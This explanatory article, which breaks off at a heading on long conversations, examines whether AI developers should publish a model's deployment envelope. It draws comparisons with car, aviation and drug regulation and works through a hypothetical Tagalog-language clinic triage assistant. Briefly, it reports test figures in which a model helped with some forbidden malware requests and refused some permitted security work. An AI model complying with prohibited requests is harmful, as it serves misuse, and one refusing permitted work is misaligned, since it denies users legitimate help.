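# Should the intended deployment envelope of a general-purpose AI model be public?

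## What is a model's deployment envelope?

An AI model's deployment envelope is the set of conditions in which its developer has tested it, intends people to use it and allows them to use it. These conditions include the tasks, the languages, the kinds of user, the length of use, the tools the model can access and the human oversight around it. The word "envelope" comes from aerospace engineering. A similar concept is the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which carmakers design an automated driving system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues for extending this concept to general AI models, because they have too many possible applications for anyone to assess their risks without a stated envelope.

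Developers already publish parts of this envelope. Other parts they share only with customers or officials, and some they may never have written down.

### The model and the people around it

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish the model from the system around it. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other components. A limit on use can be part of either the model or the system.

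The developer makes the model, the deployer builds it into a product or service, and the user uses that product or service. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. When they are separate, the developer may not know what the deployer will build. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) starts from the observation that general-purpose models are often deployed before their use cases are defined.

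The European Union's AI Act uses different terms. In the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the developer is a "provider", a company that builds a model into a system is a "downstream provider", and an organisation that uses an AI system in its work is a "deployer", whoever built the system.

In an evaluation, someone gives a model tasks under chosen conditions and grades the responses. The result is good evidence of how the model behaves under those conditions and weaker evidence of how it behaves under any others.

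### Four parts of the envelope

**Tested conditions** are the conditions under which the developer has evidence of how the model behaves. The evidence may be unflattering and still count. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, give a way to measure how much ground a set of tests covers. Their example is a chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. They start from a broad requirement, that the chatbot must not increase transmission, and break it into criteria that a grader can check against a single reply. One is that the chatbot asks about vaccination status when it does not know it. Another is that it declines questions about other diseases. Experts give each criterion *a* a weight *w(a)* according to how much harm a failure would do, and coverage is the weighted share of criteria on which someone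 has recorded a verdict:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{covered}} w(a)}{\sum_{a \in \text{all}} w(a)}$$

Say the vaccination criterion weighs 3 and the other-diseases criterion weighs 1. An evaluation that checks only the vaccination criterion has a coverage of 75%, and the figure stays at 75% if the chatbot fails. Hollek and colleagues report the pass rate separately, since a perfect score on a sliver of the envelope would otherwise look like a perfect score. (They use "operational envelope" for the range of acceptable behaviour in a declared setting, which is narrower than the deployment envelope.)

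**Intended uses** are the uses that the developer says or implies the model is for, including in its marketing. The EU's definition of an AI system's "intended purpose" covers promotional and sales materials as well as the instructions and technical documentation. A sales team can therefore widen a product's intended uses without any new testing.

**Permitted uses** are those that the developer's contracts and policies allow. Developers mostly define them through a usage policy that lists what customers may not do. They also allow some uses only under certain conditions. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, a customer may use Claude models to help decide on a loan or a job application, provided that a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the applicant knows that AI played a part. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) similarly prohibit automating high-stakes actions in areas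 such as housing and insurance without human review.

**Enforced limits** are the restrictions software or access rules impose. They include refusals the developer has trained into the model, input and output filters, and account suspensions. Two customers of the same model can face different enforced limits because Anthropic lets some customers apply for adjusted safeguards in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

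Out-of-envelope use is use outside one or more of these parts, so the term is vague unless the writer specifies which. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what developers disclose, has separate items for permitted uses, permitted users and how a developer enforces its policy, so a company can do well on one and badly on another.

### How the parts come apart

In practice, the four parts don't match: the uses that developers test, market, permit and leave unblocked differ, and any one of these groups can include uses that another leaves out.

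Language is the clearest example of a use that is permitted but, as far as outsiders can tell, untested. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives scores for four Claude models in fifteen languages on a set of exam-style questions. Tagalog, one of the main languages of the Philippines, is not among the fifteen. Anthropic describes Claude as capable in many other languages and advises customers to test the ones they need, and nothing in its usage policy bars Tagalog. The lack of a published score probably matters more for some models than for others. In Yoruba, the weakest language on the list, Claude Fable 5.2's score is 98.5% of its English score, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's is 87.0%. Readers could also miss that Anthropic ran all the models at their maximum effort setting. A deployer who picks a lower setting is outside the published test conditions, even in a tested language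 such as French.

Anthropic may have tested Tagalog and not published the result. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer skipped a test or ran it and didn't publish it, and that is a good part of the case for disclosure.

Developers also test uses they forbid, because they need to know how much damage the model could do. Anthropic bans all work on chemical and biological weapons, yet the model report on its Transparency Hub describes three automated tests related to such weapons that it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026). The company treats the model as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon of this kind. A list of tested conditions would therefore be a poor guide to recommended uses, and anyone who publishes one has to say which tests were meant to measure potential harm.

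Microsoft's Copilot is the best-known case of a use that is marketed but disclaimed. Microsoft promotes Copilot as an everyday assistant, but ITPro reported that its terms of use described it as "for entertainment purposes only" and warned people against relying on it for important advice. Microsoft called this legacy language from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing and said it would change it. Office Watch found the clause only in the terms for individuals, so it applied less widely than the headlines suggested. The clause looks more like neglect than strategy. Still, an individual customer who compared the marketing with the terms would have found incompatible accounts of what Copilot was for.

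The gap between what developers forbid and what they block is easier to measure. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5, working as a coding agent, 61 cyber-related requests that break the usage policy, such as requests to write malware, and ran each one ten times. The model refused in 84.3% of runs, which leaves about 96 of 610 in which it did not. Anthropic tested the model without the extra safeguards in its products, so the real gap is probably smaller. Anthropic also ran 61 sensitive but permitted security requests ten times each. The model helped in 98.9% of those runs, so it failed to help with something allowed about seven times. Anthropic accordingly tells users that being blocked does not in itself mean they have broken a rule.

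### An example: the clinic at night

Many patients of a hypothetical clinic write to it in Tagalog. The clinic builds a message assistant on a general-purpose model and runs it from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., when no clinician is on duty. The assistant ranks each message by urgency and replies in Tagalog. It answers routine questions about appointments or opening hours. When a patient describes symptoms, it tells them either to seek emergency care or to wait until morning. Every reply carries a notice that an AI wrote it. A nurse reads the night's messages at 8 a.m.

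The clinic is the deployer and the patients are the users. The developer is also hypothetical. In this example, its language scores, marketing and usage policy match Anthropic's, and it has published no test of medical triage in Tagalog.

Anthropic's *Transform healthcare from insight to action* page advertises Claude for sorting hundreds of patient messages a day, picking out the urgent ones, drafting replies to routine questions and routing the rest to experts. In an announcement about its healthcare products, Anthropic describes the same service as support for care teams. Both descriptions assume that staff will receive Claude's output.

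The usage policy is stricter. Its high-risk uses include interpreting a person's symptoms for triage and setting triage priority. A qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches a patient who might rely on it.

| Part of the envelope | The developer's position | The clinic's night assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions | Published scores for fifteen languages, without Tagalog; no published test of triage in Tagalog | Outside, as far as anyone but the developer can tell |
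| Intended uses | Markets message sorting and draft replies for care teams | Partly inside: sorting fits, but symptom advice with no staff present is doubtful |
| Permitted uses | Allows symptom triage if a qualified person reviews it first | Outside, because nobody reviews the advice before it goes out |
| Enforced limits | No block on Tagalog and no check that a reviewer exists | Inside: the assistant runs without obstruction |

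Changing one fact at a time shows that the rows are independent. If the clinic hires a night nurse who approves every piece of symptom advice before it goes out, the assistant's use becomes permitted, but the evidence about Tagalog is as limited as before. If the patients instead write in Spanish, the published scores cover their language, though those scores come from exam questions, which are very different from frightened messages at two in the morning. The clinic would also still be breaking the policy, because no one reviews the advice.

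Another developer's rules might change the permitted row slightly. OpenAI bars tools that give people tailored advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" when that kind of advice requires a licence. The night assistant very likely breaks that rule too, although a clinic could try to argue that a doctor who designed its triage rules was appropriately involved.

Day to day, the clinic notices the bottom row, because the assistant works and answers in what looks like good Tagalog. To find the problem in the permitted row, someone at the clinic has to read the usage policy closely. To find the problem in the tested row, they have to notice that a language is missing from a table. The patients are unlikely to see either document.

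### Public to whom?

"Public" is a matter of degree. A developer can let everyone read the information, including patients, journalists and rivals. It can also limit access to paying customers who have signed a contract, to outside auditors who promise confidentiality and publish at most their conclusions, or to regulators.

These levels have different consequences for the clinic. If the developer tells its customers that it has never tested the model on triage in Tagalog, the clinic can run its own test or drop the plan, but the patients still depend on the clinic to act. If only auditors know, the clinic gets at most their verdict, and a general verdict on the model may not cover Tagalog. A regulator could order a change if it has the power to do so and has noticed the problem.

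One part of the envelope can also be public while some exceptions to it are not. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their usage policies, but Anthropic may agree to different use restrictions with certain government customers, and OpenAI grants specific partners case-by-case exceptions, which can come with their own written terms.

Timing also matters. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes entries for which audiences received the results at each stage and which legal or strategic constraints limited publication. It also allows steps between publishing and withholding, such as cryptographic commitments, in which a developer publishes a digital fingerprint of a document but keeps the document private. Anyone who later obtains the document can check whether it has changed since the fingerprint was made.

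A developer could decide separately which of the four parts to disclose to each of the four audiences. For example, it might publish its permitted uses but share the details of some tests only with auditors. The question is therefore which parts should be open to whom, since a single yes or no would miss most of these differences.

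## How do cars, aircraft and medical products state their limits?

Makers of driverless cars, aircraft and medical products already state the conditions their products are intended for. The industries differ in who checks the statement, who can read it and whether users may legally go beyond it. Most of the vocabulary for an AI model's deployment envelope comes from driverless cars, but prescription drugs are probably the better guide to how people would use the model.

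### What an operational design domain contains

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that defines the vocabulary of automated driving. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, reproduces the standard's definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include places, times of day, weather, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Because the definition covers single features, one car can have several ODDs, such as one for motorways and another for parking.

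J3016 also sorts driving systems into levels. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, summarises them in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 2 system steers and brakes in some circumstances while the driver stays fully engaged. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances but can prompt the driver to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, doesn't need anyone ready to take over as long as it stays in its domain. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere. The level depends on the role designers expect the human to play, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, so a Level 2 system is still Level 2 if the driver falls asleep.

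Engineers describe a domain by working through a standard list of attributes. The international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503) arranges static and dynamic attributes in a hierarchy. Its top headings, like those of the British specification PAS 1883, are scenery (road types, junctions, roadworks), environmental conditions (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own speed). Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good. The other is a vehicle that stays within a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

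A list of ranges can still mislead, because conditions interact. A car might cope with 65 mph and with heavy rain but not with both together. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the list of parameters and ranges the taxonomy and the relations between them the ontology. They consider some of these relations almost impossible to define in advance, particularly where weather is involved. Their alternative is to build the domain afterwards from recorded data. Each recorded condition known to be inside the domain gives a new condition *x* a closeness score *α<sub>i</sub>(x)* between 0 and 1, and the scores combine as follows:

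$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The new condition counts as inside if *α(x)* reaches a set threshold. With three recorded conditions and scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, *α(x)* is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.76, which is inside at a threshold of 0.7 and outside at 0.8. If a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method shrinks the reach of the recorded points nearest to it. Christensen and colleagues validated this on synthetic benchmarks and one aviation case, so it is some way from routine practice. A domain built this way reflects the conditions tested more than what the designers intended.

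### How a car leaves its domain

Under University of York guidance on assuring autonomous systems, developers should show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can do this by handing control back to a human or by reaching a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop in the safest available place.

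An automated car can use a map to predict when a trip would leave its permitted area, and can refuse that trip. Fog or ice is harder to handle because it may degrade the sensors the car needs to detect it. In such conditions, a Level 3 car alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over, while a Level 4 car has to manage without anyone taking over.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer applying to deploy autonomous cars to list the conditions in which they cannot drive reliably. The manufacturer must also explain how a car identifies weather bad enough to require a minimal risk condition, and what the car does next, such as handing control to a remote driver, moving out of the active lanes or continuing to a safe place to stop. It must certify that it has designed the cars to be incapable of driving themselves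 outside their intended operating domain, so the intended uses and the enforced limits are supposed to coincide. These rules do not cover Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. The plaintiffs who won a 2025 verdict against Tesla had argued that Autopilot should not have worked on the road where the crash happened.

A driverless car can also cause problems by stopping. When the robotaxi company Waymo sought to expand in 2026, San Diego's public transport agency objected that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks, citing the December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. California now requires quarterly reports on immobilised driverless vehicles.

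### A published domain: Waymo in California

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers both of the company's vehicle models, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai, and its contents fit in a small table.

| Attribute | Waymo's domain for driverless service in California |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types that a taxi or delivery service can reach, including freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
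| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | All hours of day and night |
| Area | Parts of Northern and Southern California, shown on maps |
| Temporary limits | Waymo may restrict some or all cars at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather |
| On meeting conditions outside the limits | The system should be able to reach a minimal risk condition |

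Only the snow rule and the maps exclude anything, and "widespread" is not quantified. The statement has become less informative as the cars have improved. The domain used to be much narrower. An earlier California DMV announcement described a permit for parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog.

Waymo can temporarily keep its cars off a road or out of a storm without changing its published domain, and the statement does not list which restrictions apply on a given day. The public therefore sees only the outer boundary, and Waymo operates somewhere inside it. This is reasonable for a company that wants to react quickly to a flooded street, but it means that passengers can learn little about tonight's service from the published domain, even when it is accurate.

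### Who gets to read a car's domain

The California DMV receives the most detail about the limits of self-driving cars. Under the rules it adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer of ordinary-sized cars must log at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain, the conditions in which the cars are meant to drive themselves, before it first applies to deploy. It then files the domain with a description of its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that the cars are safe enough. The manufacturer must file an amendment and wait for approval before it adds a road type or an area, changes its operating hours, drops a listed restriction or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. The DMV can also shrink the domain, for example by area or weather, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

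Other readers get less information than California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Local authorities receive a written notice of the operating domain, roads, hours and start date. Buyers of self-driving cars must accept an agreement explaining the system's capabilities and restrictions. For Level 3 cars, the manufacturer must also describe the domain on a public website and give the same description to first responders. The rules do not require a website description for driverless taxis, but anyone can read Waymo's domain because the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid passenger services, hosts the statement. The safety case goes to the DMV, and the deployment rules do not require anyone to publish it.

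Publishing the domain gave the public only limited influence. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records 29 supportive responses and two protests to Waymo's latest expansion, with one protest from the San Diego transport agency. Commission staff rejected both protests as outside the permitted grounds, partly because road safety is the DMV's responsibility, and the DMV had approved the larger domain before Waymo filed with the commission. Staff did ask Waymo for more detail on unaccompanied children and rider safety during disruptions, both of which are within the commission's remit.

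At the federal level, NHTSA collects crash reports, with a five-day deadline for the most serious, and publishes most of their contents. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the automation system, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was within its operational design domain at the time. NHTSA can refuse a claim, but a company that has published its domain may still be able to withhold whether a particular crash happened inside it. An outsider could usually guess this for Waymo, whose domain is near-universal. For a hands-free feature limited to certain motorways in certain conditions, that field may be the most useful one on the form. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to these redactions and argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.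 It also notes that a company must report only the crashes it learns of. Ford learned of a fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system two weeks later, from a social media post.

The United Nations vehicle rules are newer and looser. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, says manufacturers must describe a domain's geographic limits, road characteristics, environmental conditions and traffic context, and present a safety case for authorities to assess. UN News (2026) reported the adoption of the global regulation in June, but the regulation does not change US law by itself. A parallel regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale is still pending. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Neither text includes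 a common taxonomy for describing domains, though the drafting group lists one as a future topic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. Two manufacturers could therefore describe the same limits in ways that are hard to compare.

### Aircraft: limits that bind the pilot

Aviation regulators publish a type certificate data sheet for each aircraft design they approve. It lists details such as airspeed limits, maximum weights, permitted engines and seating, and anyone can download it. Pilots work from the flight manual, whose limitations section the regulator also approves. US federal rules forbid pilots to fly outside those limitations except as far as an emergency requires.

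For the Cessna 172S, a common training aircraft, the limitations include a maximum take-off weight of 2,550 pounds, a never-exceed speed of 163 knots and a ban on flight into known icing. The speed limit also appears as a red line on the airspeed indicator, so a pilot can see the needle approaching it without having to remember a document. A clinic has no similar warning when it has to notice that a language is missing from a table of an AI model's test scores.

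The published limit also includes a safety margin. Under the certification rules that long applied to small aircraft, the never-exceed speed could be at most 90% of the highest speed shown to be safe in flight tests. Manufacturers therefore test a wider range of speeds than pilots may use, to establish that the permitted range has room for error. AI developers also test beyond their permitted uses, but they do it to measure how dangerous the model could be.

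Aviation is also broadening the use of a term from driverless cars, the "operational design domain". Christensen and colleagues note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies it to any AI-based system.

### Medical products: limits that doctors may exceed

A US drug label is public, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves its text. Its indications section lists the conditions and patients for which the manufacturer has shown the drug to be safe and effective. Medical devices have an equivalent statement of indications for use.

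A drug's label also has to disclose certain gaps in the evidence. If the evidence does not support using a drug in children, federal rules generally require the sentence "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." A doctor who reads the label therefore knows that the evidence is missing, but if an AI developer publishes no Tagalog score for a model, readers can't tell whether the developer tested it in Tagalog.

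Doctors may nonetheless prescribe a drug for a use that isn't on the label. This off-label use is legal because the FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states. It can be good medicine, especially for children and people with rare diseases, because companies may never run trials for them. But Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006) that 21% of the use of common drugs in the United States in 2001 was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. A public label evidently doesn't prevent off-label use, but it gives the doctor, the patient and later perhaps a court a shared reference for when a prescription has gone beyond the evidence behind the drug's approval.

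Doctors may prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, but its manufacturer may not promote it for them. Warner-Lambert promoted its epilepsy drug Neurontin for bipolar disorder, among other unapproved uses, even though a study had found that a placebo worked as well or better. In 2004 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million.

The limits on promoting medical products for unapproved, or off-label, uses have since become somewhat less clear. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned a sales representative's conviction for off-label promotion on free-speech grounds. FDA guidance from January 2025 explains how companies may send doctors scientific information about unapproved uses, such as journal articles, if it is truthful and comes with suitable disclosures. A company still takes a serious legal risk if it builds a sales campaign around an unapproved use.

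### Inferring intended use from marketing

All this depends on knowing what a product is for, and device regulators don't rely only on the maker's stated purpose. US regulations define intended use by the "objective intent" of those responsible for the product. Evidence of that intent can include the label, advertisements, what sales staff tell customers, and the product's design and distribution. The FDA clarified in 2021 that an approved product does not gain a new intended use solely because the company knows doctors are using it for something else.

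The FDA can treat a company's disclaimer as evidence of a product's intended use, but other evidence can outweigh it. In July 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, about a feature that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP presented the feature as a wellness tool and disclaimed medical use. The FDA still treated it as an unauthorised medical device, reasoning that a blood pressure estimate is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Six months later the agency loosened its wellness guidance to leave more room for such features, which suggests that it has considerable discretion in judging intended use.

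EU law puts more weight on what the manufacturer says, but it also counts sales material. The Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose by the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation, much as the AI Act later did for AI systems. It also bans claims that suggest uses beyond those assessed. A disclaimer of medical use can succeed if the manufacturer's other material is consistent with it. BioSemi sold equipment for recording brain activity and said it was not for medical use. In a 2012 case about the company, the EU's Court of Justice held that such equipment is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose.

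California has a similar but narrower rule for cars, which bars manufacturers from using terms likely to make a reasonable person believe that a car is autonomous when it isn't. If Microsoft's Copilot had been a medical device, regulators would have considered its advertisements as well as the clause saying it was for entertainment only.

### What carries over to AI models

The sentence about children on a drug label would be the easiest to copy. An AI developer could write "We have not tested medical triage in Tagalog" without running any new tests, and this would have warned the clinic with the night assistant. A developer cannot list every untested use. Drug labeling rules address this problem by requiring statements about a few groups that often matter, such as children and pregnant women, and a developer could do the same for widely spoken languages and high-risk tasks. California's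 list of changes that reopen a permit would also transfer fairly well, since a developer could commit to revising its statement whenever it adds a tool or begins marketing the model for a new field.

Other parts of these systems depend on the product having a bounded function. A car's surroundings vary enormously, but its function is always to drive, which is why Waymo can state its domain under six headings. The function of a general-purpose model varies, and Khlaaf had to propose a new taxonomy to apply the operational design domain to AI.

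Software can measure some of the conditions under which an AI model is used, but not others. It can detect that a message is in Tagalog or that it arrived at 2 a.m., about as reliably as a car can read a map. It can't check that the person approving a triage decision is a nurse, or that anyone reads the output before the patient does. Several of the conditions that matter most for AI models concern people and institutions, and the model has no sensor for those. The method of Christensen and colleagues assumes that a set of continuous parameters can describe each operating condition, which works for altitude but not for "a qualified professional reviewed this".

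Drug labels can include vague conditions because a licensed doctor interprets them for the patient. The doctor has a professional duty to the patient and may have to answer for a bad decision. The FDA has also checked the label before the doctor sees it. A general-purpose model often reaches its users without either safeguard. The deployer may have no relevant training, and no US or EU agency approves the model's intended uses before release. Customers, researchers and journalists would have to do some of the checking that the FDA does for drugs, and they can do it only if the developer publishes the evidence along with the limits.

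## Can a general-purpose model have a defined envelope?

A developer can define an envelope for a general-purpose model by working through one use at a time and marking everything else as untested. People will use the model in far too many combinations of conditions for the developer to test them all. Some limits therefore work better when they apply to consequences, tools or human review, whatever the task.

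### Khlaaf's framework

Khlaaf holds that nobody can assess a general model's risks without a stated envelope. She wrote her proposal for the security firm Trail of Bits in 2023 and posted it on a preprint server in June 2026. She thinks most assessments measure a model's general properties and ignore where people will use it. She also objects to calling a model safe once it does what its designers intended. A system can meet its specification and still hurt people, so assessors have to look for harm in the intended use itself.

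Her method starts by describing a use under five headings.

| Heading | What the assessor records | The clinic's night assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | One of 17 areas, such as law, finance or human health | Human health |
| Users and agents | Who uses the system, whom it affects, and what any human in the loop is there to do | Patients, and a nurse who reads the messages at 8 a.m. |
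| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data, the model or the interface | The interface, because replies go straight to patients |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, race and language | Language, age and health status |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose or expose, such as data, money or staff | Patients' messages |

The assessor then goes through combinations of these headings and writes down each hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to harm. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training images include too few people with darker skin. The entry for this hazard lists human health as the domain, training data as the vector, race as the protected characteristic and a missed cancer as the potential effect. The assessor gives each hazard a rating that combines severity with likelihood.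 In the template, Khlaaf rates the missed cancer as critical and probable, and the assessor would rate it again after any fix.

Likelihood is the weak point, because Khlaaf's paper doesn't cover how to estimate it. She notes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so without test data, "probable" is an educated guess. Her headings also omit conversation length, although she invites others to extend them.

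Her central rule is that a general model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this to the type certificates that regulators issue for particular aircraft designs. Nobody certifies a generic vehicle for every environment, and she thinks waiting until someone can evaluate a model for every conceivable task is equally unproductive.

The comparison fits the clinic's assistant better than the model inside it. The model is more like an engine that many aircraft could use. Aviation regulators certify engines separately, with their own operating limits, and the aircraft's maker has to respect those limits. If the analogy holds, the developer should document the model's operating limits, and the clinic should document the assistant it has built.

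### The case against a defined envelope

People find new uses for a model after its release, and a developer can't assess a use that nobody has thought of. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) explains that this problem is recent. Developers used to build one model per problem, such as deciding on a loan, so the model and its use were effectively the same. A general-purpose model isn't tied to one use. The paper also distinguishes a use from a task. Summarising a film review for yourself and summarising a legal contract are the same task, but a mistake in the contract summary could be expensive. If a developer lists "summarisation" among its tested tasks, a law firm therefore learns little about whether the model is suitable for contracts.

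Risk standards offer limited help in defining an envelope. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) states that risk management begins by fixing a system's intended application, operating conditions and boundaries, but that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses. This makes the list finite but leaves out whatever the developer failed to foresee.

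An envelope is also difficult to define when the inputs are in natural language. Christensen and colleagues point out that even a domain built from measurable parameters, such as speed and altitude, only approximates real conditions, and a patient's message has no parameters like these. "The pain has gone" and "the pain has not gone" differ by one word and may need opposite answers, so similar wording doesn't reliably show that a message resembles the ones in a test.

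Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, may also fail to predict behaviour in use. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) measures how often models refuse harmful requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores, but only because moderation software blocked every prompt before it reached them. The scores reflect a limit enforced by that software and are no evidence of how either model would respond to a customer whose requests got past it.

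These objections show that no one can draw one complete boundary around a model. They are weaker against Khlaaf's rule, because she asks for an assessment of each intended use and never claims to know all the uses in advance. The problem with benchmarks applies whether or not a developer defines an envelope, because developers depend on the same scores either way.

### Limits that don't depend on the task

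A developer can also state limits that apply to any use, including those nobody has invented yet. It could require a qualified person to check the output wherever a mistake might injure someone. Khlaaf's severity scale, which runs from minor errors without lasting harm up to death and permanent disability, could supply the thresholds. Someone still has to judge the consequences of a mistake, which can be hard. For example, a patient who asks when the clinic opens may be asking because of chest pain.

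Limits on tool access are easier to enforce. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) contrasts two kinds of agent, meaning models that act through tools as well as writing text. General-purpose agents can edit files, run commands and use the internet, while domain-specific agents have only the tools their tasks require. If the clinic's assistant has no tool for changing prescriptions, it can't change one, whatever a patient writes, though it can still give bad advice about the dose.

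Some researchers have started to specify such limits formally. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's "operational envelope" partly by the actions it may take, the domains it may reason about, the safety properties that must always hold and the regulations that apply to its decisions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls for a bounded mission envelope before testing begins, so that testers can draw their scenarios from it.

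Human oversight can also be a limit, for example if a nurse has to approve the night assistant's advice. But limits of this kind only restrict how much harm the assistant can do. Someone still has to test the assistant to learn whether it works.

### How many tests full coverage would take

Imagine a developer that wants to test a model in 12 languages and 20 domains, at 4 conversation lengths, with 3 levels of tool access and 3 groups of users. The number of combinations is

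$$12 \times 20 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 8{,}640$$

The "rule of three" gives the number of trials that each combination needs. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

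So 300 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1%.

| Highest plausible failure rate | Trials per combination | Trials for all 8,640 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 2.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 26 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 259 million |

Software can run millions of trials, but grading them is harder. At a minute per response, grading the top row alone would take a person about 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. Automated graders are faster but less reliable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which government AI institutes compared an AI grader with human annotators in ten languages. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese, which is too much disagreement for such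 a grader to confirm a failure rate below 1%.

The rule also depends on assumptions that AI tests often break. The trials must be independent and randomly sampled from real use, so 300 rewordings of one message are worth little more than a single trial. The failure rate must stay constant, so the developer has to restart the count for each new model version. The rule also applies only if no trial fails. After one failure, the developer needs about 475 trials for the same 1% bound.

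Testing thousands of combinations also means that some will pass by luck. If the model failed 1% of the time in every combination, about 420 of the 8,640 would still get through 300 trials without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% in all of them at once, the developer would need roughly 1,200 clean trials for each, or more than 10 million altogether. A good model could also look worse than it is, because one with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in about a quarter of the combinations if each were tested 300 times.

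Published tests are much smaller. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave no unsafe responses to 75 prompts in English. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 4%. The model gave 5 unsafe responses to the same prompts in Tagalog, a rate of 6.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%.

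A developer can bound the average failure rate at 1% by drawing 300 trials at random from all real use, without testing every combination. But the average can conceal a combination that always fails. If that combination made up 1 in 8,640 uses, it would have only a 3% chance of appearing in the sample. The average can also conceal poor performance on more common uses. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89 overall but 0.42 on requests for advice in heavily regulated industries.

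Another shortcut is to choose combinations so that every pair of conditions appears together at least once, such as Tagalog with health and Tagalog with long conversations. That takes 240 combinations, or 72,000 trials at the 1% level. This works if failures come from one or two conditions, but it may miss a failure that requires three. The developer can also group combinations by how serious a failure would be. If it reserved the 1-in-10,000 standard for three dangerous domains and accepted 1 in 100 elsewhere, it would need about 41 million trials instead of the 259 million required by the uniform standard.

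Khlaaf's rule reduces testing the most. A clinic that uses the model in one language and one domain, with one group of users, no tools and two conversation lengths, has two combinations to test and needs 600 trials for the 1% bound.

### Long conversations

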